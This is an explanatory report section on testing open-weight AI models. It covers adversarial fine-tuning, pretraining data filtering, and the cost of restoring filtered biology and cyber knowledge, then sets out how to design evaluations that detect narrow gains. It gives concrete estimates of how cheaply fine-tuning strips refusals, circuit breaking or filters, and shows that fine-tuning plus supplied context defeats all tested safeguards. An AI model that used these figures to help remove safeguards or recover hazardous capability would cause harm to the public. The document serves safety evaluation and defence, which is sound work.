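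This progress affects the study's cyber finding more than its method. Fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss's cyber performance because the model handled long tasks poorly. Newer open models handle them much better, so the same amount of specialist training might now have a larger effect. The 2025 results can't show whether it would, so a team would have to repeat the test on a current model and try as hard as OpenAI did.

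### Later tests by developers

Some developers now support this kind of testing in principle. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai, call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step" for open-weight release. They also argue that an assessor should judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, and set the danger threshold lower than for a closed model.

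Z.ai did part of this with GLM-5.3. The company published the model's scores on two cyber tests and released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of staged release, which gave outsiders time to examine the model before the decision became irreversible. But in describing the release, they do not mention whether anyone fine-tuned GLM-5.3 for attacks, and two weeks is a short time for that work.

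Moonshot AI came closer to a controlled experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested two versions on an internal benchmark that requires writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws, with three attempts at each. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

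The comparison is informative because the two versions differ mainly in the data Moonshot removed, whereas OpenAI had to compare gpt-oss with a different model. Moonshot defends accepting a score as high as 81% with an argument similar to OpenAI's about gpt-oss. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and it expects open access to help people who defend old software.

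However, this was not an adversarial fine-tuning test, which would retrain the released model on security tasks and record how far the score rose and at what cost. The 90.5% is a rough guide to what an attacker might recover, but not an upper limit, since someone training only for exploits could exceed what Moonshot's broad training reached.

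## Restoring knowledge that was left out of training

Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in a model's weights, so anyone who removes the refusals gets the knowledge as well. Data filtering keeps hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. If fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, as the wrapper hypothesis holds, filtering should be much harder to undo than refusal training, because someone has to teach the model the missing subject. OpenAI saw little effect from halving some of gpt-oss's biology data, but three groups of researchers have studied models trained without most or all of the material on a subject and measured what it takes to restore the knowledge.

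### How a filter decides what to remove

Suppose a developer wants a model that knows nothing about Portuguese tax law. Removing every document that contains the word "tax" would also remove news reports, novels and much of economics, while removing only the tax code would leave thousands of web pages that explain it. People can't read hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter has to be automatic, and it will remove some unrelated documents and miss some relevant ones.

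O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for a set of language models, using a quick check and then a more careful one. A program first searched every document for specialist terms and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the total. A small language model that the researchers had trained on labelled examples could then classify the remaining documents by their meaning, so that an ordinary biology text with two of the terms could stay. The second check used about 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

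The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. From the main body of training data, they dropped every document that the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the total. For the shorter final stage of pretraining, which used higher-quality text, they tried two versions of the filter. The strict version again dropped everything flagged, 9.4% of the documents. The milder version also used the careful check and dropped 5.0%.

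### What recovery cost measures

Recovery cost is the computation, in operations or dollars, needed to restore an ability that filtering removed. To measure it, researchers need two models of the same size and design, one trained on filtered data and the other on everything. They fine-tune the filtered model on the missing material until it performs as well as the unfiltered one, and count the computation used. A common rule of thumb is

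C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the fine-tuning data, counting repeats. The totals are so large that researchers often use exaFLOPs, or billions of billions of operations. Maiwald and colleagues, who measured recovery cost in models of proteins, assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its top speed. At that rate an exaFLOP costs about $3.30.

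The result depends on the unfiltered model used as the target. If that model knew little about the subject, the filtered model has little to regain and will need little computation to match it. The result also depends on the test, since a model may recover its score on one test well before another. The figure covers only computation, so it leaves out the work of finding suitable data and the failed attempts of someone still learning to fine-tune.

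### A language model without hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models trained on filtered data saw some documents more than once so that every model had the same amount of training. The researchers stopped at 550 billion tokens to save computation for the filtering experiments, so even the unfiltered model was not an expert in hazard-related biology. It answered about half the questions correctly on a four-option test of the subject, where guessing would give 25%.

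The filtered models did much worse on the hazardous subject. On the harder version of the test, which gave no list of options, they scored no better than chance. Their scores on general tests did not fall, including on a version of MMLU without its four biology-related subjects.

The researchers then compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards a developer can add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains a model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity, while harmless text produces the same activity as before. The knowledge may still be in the weights, but the model can no longer use it normally.

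| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Lowered the score | Lowered it slightly more |
| Questions without options | Lowered the score to chance | Lowered it slightly less |
| Fine-tuning on hazard-related text | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Failed more than ten times sooner |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary text | Unaffected | Quickly stopped working |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | No protection | Some protection |
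| Hazard-related fine-tuning, then answer supplied in the prompt | No protection | No protection |

Without tampering, the two safeguards performed about equally well, so an assessor who tested only the released models would have had little reason to prefer one. The two differed once the models were fine-tuned. Earlier safeguards of this kind had typically failed within a few hundred steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights), and some within a few dozen. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related scientific text, more than in any comparable study the researchers found.

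Filtering also held up when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia-style text, but circuit breaking soon failed. Someone who adapts an open-weight model for office work could therefore disable circuit breaking without knowing it was there.

In one exception, the filtered models improved on the multiple-choice questions when the researchers interfered directly with the models' internal activity instead of changing their weights. They did not improve on the questions without options, so the interference may have made them better at guessing from the options without teaching them any biology. Circuit breaking resisted this interference better than filtering did on the multiple-choice questions, and models with both safeguards were the most robust overall.

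O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another AI model rewrite specialist papers to make their content false, then added the results to the last stage of pretraining. They expected the false beliefs to interfere with later learning. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the subject during fine-tuning, but there was no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. The AI model also rewrote each paper separately, so the false papers probably didn't form a consistent set of beliefs.

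### When the prompt contains the missing information

Filtering training data removes a model's knowledge of a subject but not its ability to use information about that subject in a prompt. A model that has never seen Portuguese tax law can still answer a question about a deduction if the prompt includes the relevant article. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, asking each question with and without the summary that contained its answer. The filtered models did well when given the summary.

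Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the summaries. A filtered model with circuit breaking could resist either fine-tuning or the summaries when an attacker used only one of them, but none of the safeguards resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the summaries.

The researchers point out that a model that only repeats what a search tool has found adds little, because a person could have used the tool directly. That argument is good for single facts but weaker for work that draws on many documents, where reading and combining them may be most of the difficulty. Filtering is meant to preserve a model's general ability at those tasks.

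Developers of closed models could use this weakness by training one model without the hazardous material and connecting it to a specialist library only for users they have vetted. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related method that confines hazardous knowledge to a small subset of the weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights from the public version and keep the complete version for trusted users. For an open-weight model, only the deletion helps, since the developer can't control what anyone connects to the model.

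### A genome model that had never seen certain viruses

Some developers also filter the training data for models of DNA and proteins, which learn from biological sequences as language models learn from text. These models are much smaller than leading language models, and developers typically release their weights. Evo 2, a model of genomes, is one of the few open-weight models of this kind whose data was explicitly filtered for safety. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Evo 2 then performed poorly on these viruses, which seemed to confirm that the filter had worked.

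*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those results would hold after fine-tuning. In one test from its BioRiskEval set, the model ranks mutations by how much they help or harm a virus's proteins. The researchers compared these rankings with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 0 would mean no relation. The version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights scored 0.034 before fine-tuning and 0.164 after 28.9 hours of it on an H100 chip, which would cost about $116 at $4 an hour. The higher score was close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered these viruses out of its training data.

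The relative improvement was almost fivefold, but the fine-tuned model was still poor at the task. A model with a correlation of 0.164 typically puts two randomly chosen mutations in the right order about 55% of the time, compared with about 51% before fine-tuning and 50% by chance. Wei and colleagues call the correlation modest and say that their results don't show a real-world threat.

The experiment also can't measure recovery cost as defined above, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to use as the target. The unfiltered protein model can't take its place, since it is a different kind of model trained on different data. An unfiltered Evo 2 might have scored 0.164 or much higher, so how much of the lost ability came back is unknown.

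Wei and colleagues also tested how far the new knowledge spread. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on some members of a group of viruses and measured how well it predicted the DNA of members they had held back. When the held-back virus was a close relative, 0.72 chip-hours of fine-tuning, or roughly $3, was enough for the model to predict its DNA as well as the harmless DNA from its original training. When the held-back viruses were more distant relatives, much longer fine-tuning helped little. In one group the model's uncertainty fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA, and in the other it did not fall significantly.

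A person restoring filtered knowledge doesn't need every missing example, because training on a few species may also restore knowledge of their close relatives. A filter that removes data on one dangerous species but leaves data on similar ones therefore gives little protection. Filtering out a whole branch of related species is more robust, because the nearest remaining relatives are then too distant to help much.

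### Knowledge that the filter did not remove

Evo 2 may already have contained some of the knowledge it showed after fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that try to predict an answer from a model's internal activity. Fitting a probe doesn't change the model's weights, so if the probe predicts well, the activity already contains information relevant to the answer, even if the model doesn't use that information in its output.

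Probes of the original Evo 2 ranked mutations with a correlation of up to 0.159, almost the same as the fine-tuned model's own rankings, and fine-tuning barely improved the probes' results. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have mostly made existing information available in the model's output, which would make this another case of eliciting an ability rather than creating one. A model can probably learn a good deal about viral genes from other genes, since the same chemistry governs both.

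However, a probe also learns from the examples used to fit it. To measure this effect, Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to a general language model of similar size that had no special training on DNA. Evo 2's best result, 0.159, was 52.8% higher than the language model's, which was therefore about 0.10. By that comparison, only about a third of Evo 2's result came from anything particular to Evo 2. On a separate test of how severely virus strains affect animals, the Evo 2 probe reached a correlation of 0.46, which was 77% higher than the language model's (about 0.26). The filter had left some relevant knowledge in Evo 2, but less than the correlations alone suggest.

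### Recovery cost at five sizes

Maiwald and colleagues made the comparison that was missing for Evo 2. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. The two models at each size had the same design and amount of training, so the unfiltered model's performance showed exactly how much the filtered one had to recover.

A protein is a chain of amino acids. The models learned by predicting amino acids that the researchers had hidden. The loss for one prediction, measured in nats, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid and ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. If the average loss rises by 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the correct answer falls by about a third, because e^(−0.4) is 0.67.

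Filtering viral proteins out of the training data reduced larger models' performance on a test of viral mutations more than smaller models'. From the smallest size to the largest, correlation on the test rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for filtered ones, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. Larger models usually learn more from the same data, so removing part of it affects them more.

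In the model with 650 million weights, removing 42 times as much data had only 1.6 times the effect. The narrowest filter, which covered only viruses that infect humans, removed 0.11% of the data and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. The widest, which included proteins that resembled viral ones, removed 4.8% and raised the loss by 0.161 nats. In the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for about 77.5% of the damage, so an average over all viruses is a poor guide to how well the filter worked on any one of them.

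To measure recovery, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins and compared them with the unfiltered models at intervals. The table gives the cost for the group of proteins that took the most computation to restore. The dollar figures for the four smaller models are based on the researchers' own assumptions about chip speed and price.

| Weights in the model | Computation for full recovery (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
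|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Recovery took more computation in larger models because they needed more computation per token and more tokens. They improved faster with each step of fine-tuning but took longer overall because they had much more to regain. The model with 650 million weights was 4.3 times larger than the one with 150 million, and its recovery took 9 to 16 times as much computation. The model with 3 billion weights was 4.6 times larger than the one with 650 million, and its recovery took three to six times as much. Two comparisons with such wide ranges are a weak basis for predicting how much computation a much larger model would need, and an earlier study of small language models by Rathi and Radford did not find that larger models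 needed a greater share of their original training data to recover.

At every size, the models recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion they had seen in pretraining. Restoring performance on the mutation test took even less compute, at most 7.1 exaFLOPs (about $23) for the largest model. When the researchers gave the largest recovered model and its unfiltered counterpart the same further training on laboratory results, the two ended with nearly identical scores, so the recovered model had evidently regained more than the ability to pass one test.

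### The side effects of recovery

Restoring the viral knowledge made the model only slightly worse on other proteins. In the model with 650 million weights, fine-tuning closed a gap in loss of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral proteins and raised the loss on other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. This means the typical probability of a correct answer rose by 43% to 55% on viral proteins and fell by 1% to 3% on other proteins.

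The viral gap depends on which proteins one counts. Maiwald and colleagues give an average of 0.161 nats for the widest filter at this size, so the larger figures presumably come from the groups that the filter affected most. Even measured against that average, the side effect was at most a sixth of the gain. Someone who compared the two versions only on non-viral proteins would have seen a very slight decline.

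Fine-tuning on permitted data also restored part of the missing ability. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the filter still had an effect. O'Brien and colleagues had found no such recovery when they fine-tuned on ordinary text, probably because ordinary text contains little biology, while non-viral proteins follow many of the same rules as viral ones. A filter's effect is likely to survive fine-tuning better when the missing subject has little in common with what users would legitimately teach the model.

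These results come from one model architecture and a single training run at each size, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance. The models were also trained for less than a third as many steps as the published models they were based on. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so a fully trained model might have more knowledge to recover. However, the researchers tested only one kind of fine-tuning, and other methods may restore the knowledge more efficiently.

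### "Orders of magnitude" more resistant, for under $100

Maiwald and colleagues write that undoing a filter takes "orders of magnitude" more computation than undoing safeguards added after pretraining, but that undoing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100. Both claims can be true because the first only compares two amounts of computation.

They estimate that one full run of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning took about ten hours on a slightly newer Nvidia chip and cost $50. The rule of thumb gives a similar answer. Six operations per weight per token, for 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens, comes to 12.6 exaFLOPs, or about $42 at the H100 rate. At $50 for 10,000 steps, each step costs half a cent, so a safeguard that fails after 300 steps costs about $1.50 to remove, and one that fails after 30 steps costs 15 cents. Filtering raised those costs by factors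 of more than 30 and more than 300, respectively, but only to about $50.

However, $50 may not be enough for a full recovery. Maiwald and colleagues say that restoring the lost performance takes at most 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues say their models resist for up to 10,000 steps, which would make $50 the cost of the longest attack they tried rather than of one that fully succeeded. If full recovery needed ten times as much training, it would cost $500. That would matter when comparing safeguards but would deter few people who were serious about causing harm.

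The attack also used far less compute than the developer did. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion in pretraining. Even the filter's careful check, at 0.83% of the training computation, took about 15 times as much compute as the attack. This is easily manageable for developers, since a filter runs once over the data and needs no more compute for a larger model. But they shouldn't expect an attacker to need anywhere near as much compute as they do.

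Larger models will cost more to restore. With the same amount of data, a model with 100 times as many weights would take about 100 times the computation, or about $5,000 instead of $50. It would also need many chips working together, which takes more skill to manage. If larger models also need more data, as the protein models did, the cost could reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. That would exclude a curious amateur but be well within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. The price of computation also tends to fall over time, and developers can't strengthen a filter once the weights are public.

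### What data and skill add to the price

These figures all assume that the attacker already has the right material in a usable form. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on a ready-made collection of specialist papers. They had also used it to choose their filter's terms, so the attack data closely matched what the filter was designed to remove. An attacker without the collection would have to know which papers mattered, collect them and remove the irrelevant ones. Its makers give it only to people who register.

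If an engineer paid $5,000 a week spent two weeks on that work, the total would be $10,050, and computation would make up about half a percent of it. These figures are invented, but they show why an estimate based only on chip-hours can mislead. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people who might want to restore the knowledge may also lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. If someone shares a finished model, others can avoid both the expense and the need for that skill.

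Data is hardly an obstacle to restoring knowledge of proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. Tax law would be similar, since tax codes are public too. Practical knowledge that people rarely write down would be harder to restore, but a model trained on public text would probably learn little of it even without filtering.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may need to control access to the models, or to the data that could restore their missing knowledge. They are fairly hopeful about data controls because their models needed examples from a family of viruses to become good at predicting it. When a narrow filter removed only some families, its effect was largely limited to those families. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that controlling data on individual species would fail if data on similar species remained public, because fine-tuning transfers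 easily between close relatives. Controls would also have to be in place before data is published, so they would help most with data that scientists have yet to collect.

### Filtering a leading model: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest published test of filtering on an open-weight model is Moonshot's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The version with the filter scored 81.0% on the company's unpublished exploit-writing test, and the version without it scored 90.5%. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as O'Brien and colleagues' models. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

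Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% of the tasks to 19.0%, but about five-sixths of the improvement over the earlier Kimi K3 remained. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The version with the security data improved on that by 57.2 points and the filtered version by 47.7. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, could reduce a model to guessing on some questions.

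Part of the explanation is that Moonshot AI filtered only the data for the further training that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro, which couldn't remove what K3 already knew. The knowledge needed to find software flaws is also harder to separate from a model's everyday skills. A model can write a poem or fix a spreadsheet without specialist biology, but finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding of code as writing the program. A model without the skills that ordinary programming tasks teach would have been of little use to Moonshot's customers.

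Moonshot AI made the test demanding by leaving the software's protective measures on. The model received the source code and a short hint, so the test measured its ability to turn a flaw into a working attack more than its ability to find one without help. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. The filter therefore lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of an existing open model to below it, which fits the company's stated aim better than a claim that the filter made the model harmless. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, the filtered model still matched Claude Mythos 5, though neither completed the hardest network.

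Moonshot's comparison shows what the filter removed, but not how hard it would be to restore. The biological studies suggest that it could be easy for someone with the right data, and people publish a lot of security material, including solutions to practice puzzles. But Moonshot also removed practice by reinforcement learning, which needs tasks that a program can set up and mark. Building these tasks takes more work than collecting documents. This kind of practice also did little for gpt-oss, although that model was far weaker at long tasks.

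Moonshot is in the best position to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore what the filter removed, because it has both the test and the unfiltered version of the model. Outsiders can fine-tune the model and see whether it improves on public cyber tests, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, they can't tell when it has fully recovered.

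## Designing an evaluation that can detect a narrow gain

To find out how much further training could add to an open-weight model's abilities, an assessor has to train the model and then test it on tasks that the new skill affects. The procedure is the same for harmless and hazardous subjects. Suppose a tax authority wants to know how good someone could make a particular open-weight model at Portuguese tax law, and the developer has trained that model to decline requests for tax advice. Before it sees any results, the authority should decide who might do the training, which tasks to set, which versions of the model to compare and how many questions to ask. Otherwise it could unintentionally favour choices that give the answer it expects.

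### The adversary and the budget

A ten-point gain from fine-tuning means little unless readers know what resources it required. An assessor should start by describing the imagined adversary's money, skills, data and tools, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss. The tax authority might assume a small firm with one competent engineer, $5,000 for computing and only published rulings as training data.

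The authority can learn more by measuring the score at several points, such as after $500, $1,500 and $5,000 of training. If the score levelled off at $1,500, a richer adversary using the same method would probably gain little. If it was still rising at $5,000, a richer adversary could do better, and the authority should report this. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure the size of an attack in several ways, including tokens, training steps, computation and effort, which makes studies hard to compare. Dollars and weeks of staff time are easiest for a policymaker to interpret, but prices change, so the authority should record computation too.

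### Harmless stand-ins for hazardous tasks

The authority can test tax law directly. In a hazardous field, the most direct test would use realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, write that they know of no such benchmark and that publishing one could be a serious security risk. Evaluators therefore use harmless stand-ins. A common one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security.

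A stand-in is useful only if its score rises when the hazardous skill does. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's biology questions test factual knowledge, whereas real work may also require a model to interpret images or use tools. A model could therefore become more useful to an attacker without answering more of these questions correctly. Using several kinds of stand-in makes the evaluation less likely to miss such a gain. For tax law, the authority could combine a multiple-choice exam, completed returns that contain mistakes, and a long task such as preparing a company's return from its accounts. If only the exam score rises, the model has probably learned facts that it can't yet use.

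### Which versions to compare

The authority needs at least three versions of the model: the original, one trained only to stop refusing, and one fine-tuned on tax law that also doesn't refuse. All three should answer the same questions with the same tools, number of attempts and marking program, since a difference in any of these can look like a difference in skill. The authority should also report the general scores next to the tax scores. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

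| Version | Tax law | Other Portuguese law | General exam | Tax questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 58% | 80% | 60% |
| Trained only to stop refusing | 50% | 58% | 80% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on tax law | 60% | 61% | 79% | 0% |

Of the 40-point rise in tax law, 30 points come from lost refusals and 10 from the specialist training. Neither effect appears in the general exam scores. The results for other Portuguese law help show how narrow the gain is. If the model had also improved by ten points there, it might simply have become better at legal exams. O'Brien and colleagues similarly tested their models on both hazard-related biology and ordinary school and college biology.

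Some of a gain may also come from practice with the test's format. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues took two finished models, one pretrained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and trained both on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions that excluded hazardous biology. Both models' scores on the hazardous subject rose by only about two points, and the filtered model stayed about ten points behind the other. Its low score therefore reflected missing knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with multiple-choice exams.

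An assessor also needs evidence that the whole procedure works. Kaplan uses a null test, which compares two batches of answers from the same model, so any difference it finds is a false alarm. An earlier version of Kaplan's method also included positive controls, which are changes with a known effect. An assessor in a hazardous field could create a positive control by fine-tuning the model on tax law, where a gain is easy to produce, and checking that the same procedure detects the gain on a tax exam. If it doesn't, a finding of no gain in the hazardous field is very weak evidence that there was none.

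### Keeping the final tasks out of training

A model that has practised on the test questions may do well on them without having learned much about the subject. The assessor therefore needs separate tasks for training, choosing among the trained versions, and the final score. In their cyber experiment, Wallace and colleagues kept the professional puzzles for the final score and used Cybench only to decide when to stop training. They first removed a few Cybench puzzles that overlapped with their other sets.

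If evaluators use the same tasks to choose a version and to measure its final score, that score will tend to be too high. Suppose the tax authority trains 40 versions that would each get 50% of questions right in the long run. On a 52-question test, the standard error of a score is about 7 points. If the 40 errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will typically score about 65%, and the authority will report a 15-point gain that doesn't exist. Retesting that version on new questions would correct this.

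The new questions shouldn't be near-copies of the training material either, such as an old question about a deduction with the amounts changed. Wei and colleagues got very different results depending on how closely their held-out examples resembled the training examples. The tax authority could report one score for new questions on the taxes covered in training, and another for questions on a tax that the training left out. The score on the covered taxes is the better guide to what an adversary could do, since adversaries can choose training material that suits their purpose. The score on the omitted tax shows how well the learning carries over to topics outside the training material.

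### Performance gap recovered

A gain of ten points is hard to interpret without knowing how much room there was for improvement. Kaunismaa and colleagues use a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares the gain with the distance to a stronger model:

PGR = (F − W) / (S − W)

The share of the gap that fine-tuning recovers is (F − W) / (S − W), where W is the weaker model's score before fine-tuning, F is its score afterwards, and S is the stronger model's score. If fine-tuning raises a model's score on a tax exam from 50% to 60%, and a leading closed model scores 90%, the fine-tuned model has recovered (60 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 25%, of the gap. A result of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the fine-tuned model has caught up with the stronger one.

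The result depends heavily on the choice of W. If W were the original model's 20%, the same fine-tuned version would have recovered 40 of 70 points, or 57%, mostly by answering questions that the original model refused. The result also depends on S. If a new closed model scores 98%, the recovered share falls from 25% to 21%, even though the fine-tuned model is as capable as before. Assessors should therefore publish the three scores along with the ratio.

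PGR is unreliable when the gap is small, which can distort an average over several tasks. If fine-tuning recovers 10 points out of 40 on one task and 4 out of 4 on another, the average PGR is 62.5%, even though the model has regained only 14 of the 44 missing points. Random error also makes PGR imprecise. In the tax example, if each model answered its own set of 385 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the PGR of 25% would run from about 10% to 40%.

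### How many questions are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For tests with right and wrong answers, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions, which at those two rates becomes

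n = 7.85 × V / (p₂ − p₁)²

V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' true scores. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the versions tend to get the same questions right, and it is 0 if each version answers a separate set of questions. In that case, V for a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and detecting the rise takes 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 questions per version.

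| True rise | Separate questions for each version | Same questions, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 each | 780 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 each | 192 |
| 50% to 70% | 90 each | 45 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. Many domain evaluations are much too small to detect modest gains. One of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss had 52 questions. If a model starts near 50%, a test of that size can reliably detect a rise only if it is at least about 26 points without pairing, or about 19 points with pairing and a correlation of 0.5. It would usually miss a ten-point gain, which could matter a great deal in a hazardous field.

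Pairing reduces the number of questions needed because it removes much of the variation in difficulty. The median reduction was a factor of 2.15 in Kotawala's analysis of 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. The saving may be larger for a fine-tuned model and its original, which probably agree with each other more often than two unrelated models do. There is no saving if the original refuses every question, because it then scores 0 on all of them, however hard they are. This is another reason to compare the fine-tuned model with a version that doesn't refuse.

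Kotawala also warns that several common statistical calculators make it easy to underestimate how many questions a paired test needs. They give the number on a scale meant for one model at a time, and a user may multiply it by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028. An assessor who made this mistake would think the test had enough power when it had only about half the questions it needed.

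All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Experts wrote three questions for each of the 52 laboratory procedures in OpenAI's test, and the company used one per procedure. Using all 156 would have added less information than tripling the number of independent questions, since a model that understands a procedure is likely to do well on all three. Miller describes an extreme case, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The true standard error was about three times what a calculation assuming independence gave, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

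An assessor who can't write more questions can ask each one several times. In one of Miller's examples, a test of 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the chance involved in choosing the questions. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. If so, the real uncertainty is 1.7 to 2.5 times what evaluators report, and the numbers in the table are best read as minimums.

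### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

Even on a large test, a model's score can rise without any gain in the capability being tested. Random guessing would score 25% on WMDP's biology questions, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Fine-tuning that taught a model only to prefer long options could therefore raise its score by 21 points. An assessor who saw only the score might conclude that the model had learned a lot of hazardous biology.

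To find out how common such shortcuts were, the researchers gave three language models the options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 180 expected if their answers had been independent at those rates. The researchers removed these 405 questions, leaving a filtered version with 868.

Their more open-ended version doesn't show the model a list of options. Instead, a program measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Guessing would still score 25%, but the model can't compare the options with one another. The researchers left out 197 questions that don't work in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, and kept 1,076.

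The effect of removing the guessable questions is clearest in the scores of two models, one trained on all the data and one trained after the researchers had strictly filtered out hazardous biology.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strictly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Difference (points) | 12.9 | 24.2 | 8.5 |

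The difference between the two models was almost three times as large on the guessable questions as on the others, which suggests that the guessable questions do require some biology. Some are probably guessable because only one option is a true statement, and a model must know the subject to recognise it. Removing the guessable questions makes the test harder to game but also discards some evidence of real knowledge. An assessor looking for a narrow gain should report the scores on both sets and give most weight to a gain that also appears in the open-ended version.

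### Marking long answers

Written answers leave less room for guessing, but they are harder to mark. Evaluators often use a keyword rubric, a list of technical details that a good answer should mention. Such a rubric works badly when one error can ruin an otherwise good answer. For example, a model could score well by naming every form and deadline for a tax return, even if it then applied the wrong rate.

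Kaunismaa and colleagues compared two methods for marking answers about hazardous chemistry. One uses keyword rubrics. In the other, an AI model splits the task into three or four stages and compares the answer with several reference answers at each stage. The reference answers don't have to be correct, because they serve only as a fixed point of comparison. To check both methods, human experts judged which answer in each of 120 pairs would be more effective. Comparison with reference answers agreed with the experts 88% of the time. The rubrics agreed 75% of the time, hardly better than the 72% achieved by simply preferring the longer answer.

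The difference was larger when the researchers planted realistic mistakes in good answers. Comparison with reference answers lowered the score for 50.9% of the mistakes, while the rubrics lowered it for only 10.5%. The researchers also tried both methods on expert-checked procedures for harmless chemistry from a scientific journal. These procedures contained about 40% of the rubric keywords, similar to answers from a fairly weak open model, while answers from a stronger closed model contained 82%. Comparison with reference answers gave the published procedures much higher scores than either model's answers.

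The rubrics did so badly here partly because their keywords came from strong AI models' answers, so responses that resembled those answers scored well whether or not the chemistry was right. This is a particular problem for measuring narrow gains, because people often fine-tune open models on a stronger model's answers. The fine-tuned model could learn the stronger model's vocabulary and score much higher on a rubric without becoming much more accurate.

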